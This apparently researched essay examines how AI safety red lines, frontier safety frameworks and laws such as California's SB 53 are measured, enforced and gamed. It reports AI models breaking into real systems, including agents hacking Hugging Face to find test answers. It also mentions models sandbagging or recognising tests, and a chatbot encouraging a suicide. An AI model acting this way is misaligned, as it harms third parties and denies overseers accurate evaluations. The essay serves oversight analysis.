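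### What a clean record can show

A million tasks without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of about three in a million. If a model commits a violation with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no violations in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. When n is large, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

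| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A developer that wants to rule out a one-in-a-million failure therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials with no second failure. A company can run that many short questions automatically. It could hardly run the simulated network intrusion three million times, which would take 300 trillion tokens at 100 million tokens per attempt.

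The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 3,000 prompts and runs 1,000 slightly different versions of each, the results may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would then still be possible.

Frequent misconduct is much easier to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 36 percent. This sample is large enough to show that the rate is too high, although it isn't the rate that ordinary users would encounter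 with safeguards on.

The same arithmetic explains why the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Suppose no AI-assisted attack has killed more than 50 people in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If each year were an independent trial with the same odds, that record would still be compatible with a yearly chance as high as just over 50 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 years without such an attack. The odds also change, because today's models can do far more than those of 2023. Smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them, but only if somebody records AI's part in each one.

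### Why a failed test is weak evidence of inability

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability if testers elicited its abilities poorly or the model deliberately underperformed. Once a model passes nearly every test, testers also have none hard enough to find the limits of its abilities.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. METR concluded that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

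By September, METR depended even more on Anthropic. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It was not paid for the work. Anthropic could edit the published summary, but METR approved the final wording. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

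When tests stop being informative, companies turn to judgement. Anthropic's February finding about how well Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think Anthropic's risk report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Outsiders can repeat a test, but they can do little to check staff opinions beyond repeating the survey.

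Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. This is reasonable because tests soon go out of date, but Anthropic concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

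*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders should be involved earlier, when the thresholds are set. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. Google itself had written the threshold, chosen how to measure it and decided what to do next. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but called this arrangement "chilling". They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety.

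### What the laws define and what they require

California and New York define a catastrophe by its outcome, while the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for capability tiers. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's related duties in August 2026 |
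| How it describes the danger | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same figures | Tiers of risk, defined by what a model can do |
| Main duties | Publish a framework, follow it and publish a report with each new model | Publish a framework and follow it | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, with independent evaluation in most cases |
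| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the definition in SB 53, as California adopted it in 2025, casualties count only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a gang used a model to write phishing emails and then ran the attack itself, 60 resulting deaths in hospitals would probably fall outside the definition.

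The definition tells companies which risks to assess, but a company doesn't break SB 53 merely because its model contributes to 51 deaths. It breaks the law if it fails to publish its framework, departs from it, doesn't report an incident or misleads the public about its compliance. Outsiders can check some of this by reading documents, which makes the law easier to enforce than a ban on the catastrophe itself. The weakness is that the company writes the rules it must obey, as Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, points out: "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

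SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit. A large developer must disclose how far third parties took part in its assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

The EU Code places more requirements on the thresholds themselves. Companies that sign it must define their tiers by capability, although they may add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Companies send the full documents to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The AI Office can therefore check more than the public in California can, provided it has staff who can challenge a company's tests.

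### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began in February, weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. Under OpenAI's framework, High cyber ability called for extra safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

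OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's accompanying safety report. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

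Nathan Calvin of Encode found the documents unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

The last point is the most persuasive. OpenAI had in effect conceded that the model might be over the cyber threshold, so the argument was about what it had promised to do next. Outsiders can't hold a company to a rule if the company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a launch, even if it discovered the ambiguity honestly. OpenAI had already treated the model as reaching the threshold, and the second condition made matters worse by replacing that threshold with an ability OpenAI couldn't measure directly. California's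 attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place, this time for models it used internally.

In September, the Midas Project made a complaint that is easier to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet the law, commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI had instead rated these models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which has no rating for loss of control.

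OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. Readers can see that the reports contain no tiers, but they can't tell whether OpenAI assigned any privately.

### Scoring the promises

Outsiders without access to a company's models can still check whether its promises are specific enough for a breach to be recognizable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored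 54 percent, so companies could close part of the gap to full marks without new science.

Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Companies hedged important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider", and often left unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account.

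The scores measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could score well with commitments that are weak or that its staff ignore. Some scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google and Meta revised their frameworks in 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has gone beyond reading companies' promises and examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

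METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to how the models had been trained to behave. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone who read only the published report would have concluded.

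The finding is less reassuring than a "low risk" verdict because it depends on the models still lacking certain abilities. Two months before the risk report came out, METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities. As models improve, Anthropic will have to rely more on safeguards and alignment, which METR found less convincing.

In November, METR published two documents about automated research at Anthropic, after the company had shared far more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had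 found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

METR saw the redacted material but could say only that a crossing was plausible. Much of the material had more than one reasonable interpretation, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. More access lets outsiders see what the company sees, but it doesn't help much when the line is hard to apply. Readers can tell even less, because they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't examine.

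### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which involved models still in development. Testers who see only the final version also cannot see how staff respond to warnings or whether monitoring covers all the company's systems, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

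METR had tried a different approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would start operating without permission. Apart from the exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld no information that mattered to its conclusions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Six METR researchers reportedly have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"). Anthropic has given up its right to veto their reports.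 It can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic has less power to redact than it had in METR's November assessment, when it could redact anything that wasn't public.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but a bank examiner represents an authority that can order changes, while METR is there at the company's invitation and can only publish what it finds.

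Sam Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI too. The program the company announced in November is narrower, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

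Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

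Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but rightly argues that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. A scoped review can answer the questions that OpenAI and the assessor agreed to ask, but someone with an employee's access might find a problem that neither had thought of. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its review is therefore valuable, because it at least lets readers find out what Apollo didn't examine.

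### Logs that only the developer holds

Checking what a model has done can take a lot of work, even though companies keep detailed records that ought to make conduct the easiest thing to check. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, staff found relevant transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

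*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Using a model as the reviewer is probably unavoidable with so many transcripts, but a model from the same family as the agents it is checking may share their blind spots.

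The violation rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because most of those transcripts gave Claude little or no opportunity to break into anything. An auditor needs to know how often the model had that opportunity, and only the company can supply that number.

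The logs show which model entered the systems, but not how much of the blame belongs to the model and how much to the people who set up the test. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's evaluation partner had then connected it to the open internet by mistake.

Government investigators can demand such records but may not get them all. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and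 refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

If these allegations are accurate, even a state with legal powers to demand evidence had trouble finding out how often agents had broken the rules. SB 53's reporting duty might not have helped. As adopted, it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state may therefore never learn of a break-in that hurts nobody, although this is the kind of early warning that makes conduct rules useful.

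## How each kind of line is weakened or gamed

A company can game a red line without changing its wording, by choosing tests or definitions that keep every model on the safe side of it. It can also rewrite the line, which outsiders find much easier to spot. Anthropic posts marked-up copies of its policy showing the changes between versions, and California's law requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to a framework, but a half-hearted test leaves no such record. Gaming can also happen without bad faith, when a team short of time stops looking once it has a convenient result.

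### Staying below a capability threshold

The choice of test and how it is scored can decide the result. Suppose a model solves a hacking puzzle in 20 percent of its attempts. If a tester gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success, the chance that it solves the puzzle is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are accurate, but only the second exceeds a threshold of 75 percent. Averages can also mislead. A model that scores 90 percent on one category of puzzle and 50 percent on three others averages only 60 percent, although it is very good at one kind of attack.

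Meta avoids both problems in its first round of cyber tests, which allows ten attempts and judges each category separately. But in its example of a high-risk result, the model must take over a realistic corporate network "without triggering any alerts/detections from standard defenses". A model that took over the whole network but set off one alarm would not meet this description. In a hospital, the alarm helps only if somebody responds before the attacker locks the files. Because the description is only an example, Meta could still rate such a model high-risk.

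Weak elicitation also produces low scores. A tester can give the model too little computing power or poor tools, or test a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's first policy set numerical rules, such as using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort expected of real attackers, because specific methods soon went out of date. The new requirement reflects the real threat more closely, but an auditor must decide what a real attacker would do before checking it, whereas the compute rule could have been checked against computing records. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a diligent tester can record a score that is too low.

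Once models pass most of the quick tests, as Anthropic's did in biology, staff have to rely on judgement. Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless they could show it was far enough below. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under this approach, companies gain much less from running uninformative tests, although staff still decide what counts as far enough below.

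Developers also have an incentive to decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that crossing higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare them crossed. Requiring a less costly response reduces that incentive, but it may also reduce the protection. It would be better to give the decision to someone who doesn't bear the cost of a delay.

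### Describing an outcome so that nothing qualifies

A developer can weaken a red line based on a forbidden outcome before any testing starts. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that two rivals' equally dangerous models would keep each other below the threshold, as the Center for AI Policy feared. The framework's glossary also limited its scope to models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so Meta might not have had to apply it to a model that only matched a rival's, though the introduction says "match or exceed". The 2026 version also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, regardless of what rivals have built.

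High severity floors exclude harm spread across many smaller incidents. Suppose criminals use one model for 400 ransomware attacks in a year, each costing its victim $4 million. The total is $1.6 billion, but no single attack comes near the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe. A high floor is reasonable if the response is drastic, because nobody would halt a company's research over a single $4 million attack. But someone then has to add up the smaller harms, and nobody is responsible for doing so if the red lines cover only single disasters.

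Companies can also be selective about scenarios. Under Meta's 2025 framework, if a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, the company was to pause development and look for other obstacles between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario and reassess the model, whose risk rating could then drop from critical to high.

Suppose staff find that a model can take over a hospital's network. They then add a scenario for another step the attackers would need, which is stopping the hospital from restoring its backups. The model fails it, and its rating drops. The lower rating may be correct if the backups work, but the staff would be looking for obstacles just after a bad result, when they have the most reason to find one. A good result did not prompt a similar search for easier routes. Meta left this procedure out of the 2026 version.

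After an attack, the developer can also dispute attribution, by replying that the attackers would have succeeded with another model.

A ban on unauthorised break-ins depends on who can give permission, so a developer might get around it with terms of service in which customers approve in advance whatever an agent does to finish a task. A risk threshold is even easier to game, because whoever chooses the inputs can largely determine the estimated risk.

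### How rivals' releases move the net-new baseline

Counting only the risks a model adds stops a company from withholding it merely because it can repeat what is in a library book. But it is hard to decide what people could already do without the model.

Take the invented hospital figures again, with 40 attempted attacks a year, a 5 percent success rate and three deaths per success. No model may add more than five deaths a year. Five developers now release models one after another, and each compares its own model with what attackers could use the day before:

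| Developer | Attackers' success rate after the release | Deaths added, compared with the day before | Deaths added, compared with a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 13% | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| C | 17% | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| D | 21% | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| E | 21% | 0 | 19.2 |

Every developer has kept to the limit, but yearly deaths have risen from 6 to 25.2. If the limit were measured against a world without AI, B would already have broken it. E's model is as capable as D's and adds nothing under the shifting measure, so E could argue that it needs no safeguards.

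The order of release also matters. If D had released first, its model would have added 19.2 deaths and failed the test. D could have passed by waiting for a less careful company to release an equally capable model, because its own would then have added no deaths. The least careful developer in effect sets the standard for everyone. Once several equivalent models are available, no company can lower the death toll by withdrawing its own, so each can truthfully say that its model makes no difference.

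E might reply that holding its model back wouldn't save anyone, which is true only if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If the other four developers block most dangerous requests and E doesn't, E is supplying something new. A fair comparison would be based on the help criminals can get from rival models with their safeguards on, not on what those models can do in a laboratory test.

Fixing the baseline at a past year keeps it from rising as new AI models are released. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared a model's help in making known weapons with "2023-level online resources", and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for biology. Under Meta's 2025 wording, an outcome was net new only if people could not cause it "with existing tools and resources", which would come to include each new AI model. In 2026 Meta added "but without access to general-purpose AI", which is an improvement but doesn't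 extend to its uplift studies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also allowed for rivals by including exceptions in their own rules.

### What the companies rewrote

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced one such exception, which appears below with the main changes by Anthropic and Meta. "Loosened" means the new wording covers fewer cases or requires a weaker response.

| Date | Company | Old rule | New rule | Effect |
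|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe | It might do so if a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Loosened |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The ability to replicate autonomously triggers stricter safeguards | This ability is a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and preparation | Loosened |
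| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | OpenAI handles persuasion "outside the Preparedness Framework" | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No exception for rivals' releases | OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Loosened, with conditions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | The security standard explicitly leaves out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
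| February 2026 | Anthropic | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone | Loosened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber operations are under "ongoing assessments" | The policy has no cyber category | Loosened, though cyber never had a formal threshold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The first research threshold is the ability to replace an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | The only research threshold is two years of AI progress in one | Loosened |
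| April 2026 | Meta | High tier: "significant uplift" | High tier: "substantially contribute" | Little change |
| April 2026 | Meta | Critical tier: "uniquely enable" | "Substantially contribute" for continued development; "uniquely enable" remains for deployment | Partly tightened |
| April 2026 | Meta | Response to a critical model: "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Loosened, at least in its summary table |
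| April 2026 | Meta | Net new: "existing tools and resources" | Adds "but without access to general-purpose AI" | Tightened |

Meta's change log overstates the improvement from the old text to the new one. According to the log, "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both upper tiers, but the high tier had never required a model to uniquely enable anything. The new text also still uses "uniquely enable" for deployment, so companies with equally dangerous models could still cite each other's models to argue that their own don't meet that standard.

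The change to Meta's response is harder to judge. Meta's summary table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the stricter main text requires validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A company under pressure could cite whichever passage suited it.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it limited its tracked risks to those that meet five criteria. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to undo, which fits persuasion badly because propaganda tends to work gradually. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These may work, but a high persuasion score would no longer trigger safeguards under OpenAI's framework.

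Before using its exception for rivals, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In the hospital example, developer E could pass the test of overall risk with no safeguards at all, so the last condition is the main protection. The public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders see that OpenAI had moved the line.

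### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

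Anthropic also says that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that reaching one would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its public case, and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it might have needed at higher levels were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had left its higher levels largely undefined, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet. It decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and openly rewrote the policy instead.

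Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the filters into use in May 2025 and narrowed the accompanying security standard the same month. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That is plausible, but the company was changing the standard just as it had to meet it.

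Critics say Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding. GovAI agrees that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it, even though a footnote had always made the pledge conditional. GovAI first reacted negatively to the new policy, mainly because the policy made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. On closer reading, GovAI became more positive, because the policy adds regular risk reports and because it thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. It still worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

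On a literal reading, Anthropic didn't break its rules, since the 2025 policy let the board approve changes. But the company didn't use the exception it had written in case rivals acted recklessly, which would have required it to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest heavily in urging the US government to act. Instead, it changed the pledge before the situation it feared had occurred. The critics are right that a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

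Anthropic still promises, more narrowly, to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safeguards when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. A model is "highly capable" if it is over the automated research threshold. If AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it by as much, the threshold would not count as crossed, because, Anthropic argues, there would be no particular reason to expect further acceleration. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

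In November 2026 Anthropic paused anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Johnson (2026) says in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay applies to the model's public release, with limits on employees' use. Amodei called the decision proactive and said Anthropic might extend the delay in January. The company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened.

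This is evidence against the idea that a company can't slow down alone, at least for six weeks. It doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a long delay while competitors overtook it. Because no threshold required the pause, outsiders have no agreed test for when it should end.

OpenAI's promised revision of its framework may be another case. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to Astra nearing the Critical level, and a company has the most reason to loosen a line when a valuable model is close to it. OpenAI did, however, rate Astra under the existing rules.

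### Diesel engines and leaking houses

Regulators in other industries have tried performance-based regulation, in which they set the results companies must achieve and let the companies decide how. Law professor Cary Coglianese argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that its popularity rests mostly on theory, with little research on how well it works.

*The Law of the Test* (2017), by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, examines how manufacturers gamed American limits on pollution from diesel engines. The rules didn't prescribe any particular technology, and regulators used a standard laboratory test to check compliance. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the test and run their full pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In the 1990s, makers of truck engines had used software that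 saved fuel but increased pollution on long motorway journeys, which the official test didn't cover. Seven manufacturers agreed to a settlement in 1998 that cost them more than $1 billion.

The diesel rules restricted results, but companies could still game the test used to measure those results. A rule that forbids a catastrophe has the same weakness if the developer relies on a fixed set of model tests to check compliance.

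A rule can also fail because there is no good test for it. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building requirements with general ones, for example that walls must keep out water. Builders put up tens of thousands of homes that leaked, and many of the frames rotted. Peter May, a political scientist who examined the case in 2003, put much of the blame on weak accountability. The rule could fail without anyone cheating, because the damage took years to appear. The problem is worse for a forbidden outcome that no one tests for in advance, since the first sign of failure may be the catastrophe itself.

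Coglianese and David Lazer suggested another approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), for cases where regulators can't easily measure the result and companies differ too much for one technical rule. The regulator requires each company to analyse its own risks and write a plan for managing them. California's law on frontier frameworks works much like this, and the rewritten frameworks show why someone other than the company needs to judge whether the plans are good enough.

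In other fields, outcome rules have not proved reliably harder to game. They work better when somebody outside the company measures the result in ordinary conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by fitting portable instruments to its cars and driving them on public roads. Nobody can measure a rare AI catastrophe this way, but an outside inspector could examine a random sample of a model's real work, including work inside the company, without telling the developer in advance which records it would check.

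## Harms that nobody listed

An inspector who reads a random sample of a model's work may find a harm that no red line mentions. Whether an existing line could have stopped the harm depends on whether anyone had listed it and whether anyone was tracking the ability behind it. The table sorts four cases by these two conditions as they stood at the time. A harm counts as listed if a treaty or a developer's framework named it, and an ability counts as tracked if a developer had set a threshold for it.

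| | Ability tracked | Ability not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm listed** | Astra finds and exploits unknown software flaws, which could lead to a cyber catastrophe. Both kinds of line apply | A drug-discovery model designs toxic molecules, which could become chemical weapons. Only the forbidden outcome applies |
| **Harm not listed** | AI agents break into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. Only the capability threshold applies | A chatbot encourages a distressed user to end their life. Neither applies |

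### How the table holds up

Astra is the easy case because a developer working from either Meta's list or OpenAI's Critical threshold would have had a reason to act before release. Meta's list includes catastrophic attacks through unknown flaws, and OpenAI's threshold covers the ability to find and exploit such flaws.

The drug-discovery case dates from 2022, before any developer had a frontier safety framework. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes how, after simple changes, a model for finding medicines generated 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. Some were new and had a higher predicted toxicity than known chemical warfare agents. Somebody would still have had to make them. But the international ban on chemical weapons applies however a weapon is designed, so it covered weapons designed with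 AI without a new rule.

In practice, though, a developer that forbids an outcome but examines only known scenarios is in effect relying on a list of abilities again. Meta's framework would also not cover this model, since it applies only to highly capable general-purpose AI. Raman and colleagues warn that general-purpose models may become more dangerous when combined with specialised tools, which testing either one alone would not show.

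Before July 2026, no developer's list of catastrophes included AI agents hacking into another company to cheat on a test. OpenAI was tracking hacking ability, however, and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. The rating didn't prevent the break-in, partly because OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. A capability threshold stops an unlisted harm only if the safeguards it triggers are active where the harm begins. The threshold works better for Astra's ordinary users. The model will normally refuse to build an exploit for a criminal who wants a dentist's patient records, although nobody would list that theft as a catastrophe.

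The chatbot case is the hardest. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 news report of a user who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. The main ability involved was holding a sympathetic conversation, which is also what makes a chatbot useful. OpenAI's newer governance framework has tiers for harmful manipulation, but it uses California's thresholds for severe harm, and one death is far below them.

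Raman and colleagues had put such deaths on their list by February 2025, under "toxicity", but their threshold refers to illegal content, large-scale physical violence and violations of human rights, so a private conversation that ends in one death might not cross it. The case shows that a harm can be missing from a list because nobody thought of it or because the drafters knew about it and left it out. Better analysis can help find the harms nobody thought of, but somebody has to decide to include the ones already known.

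### Slow harms and thinly spread harms

Meta and OpenAI both leave out harms that are neither instantaneous nor irremediable, and OpenAI also leaves out those it can't measure.
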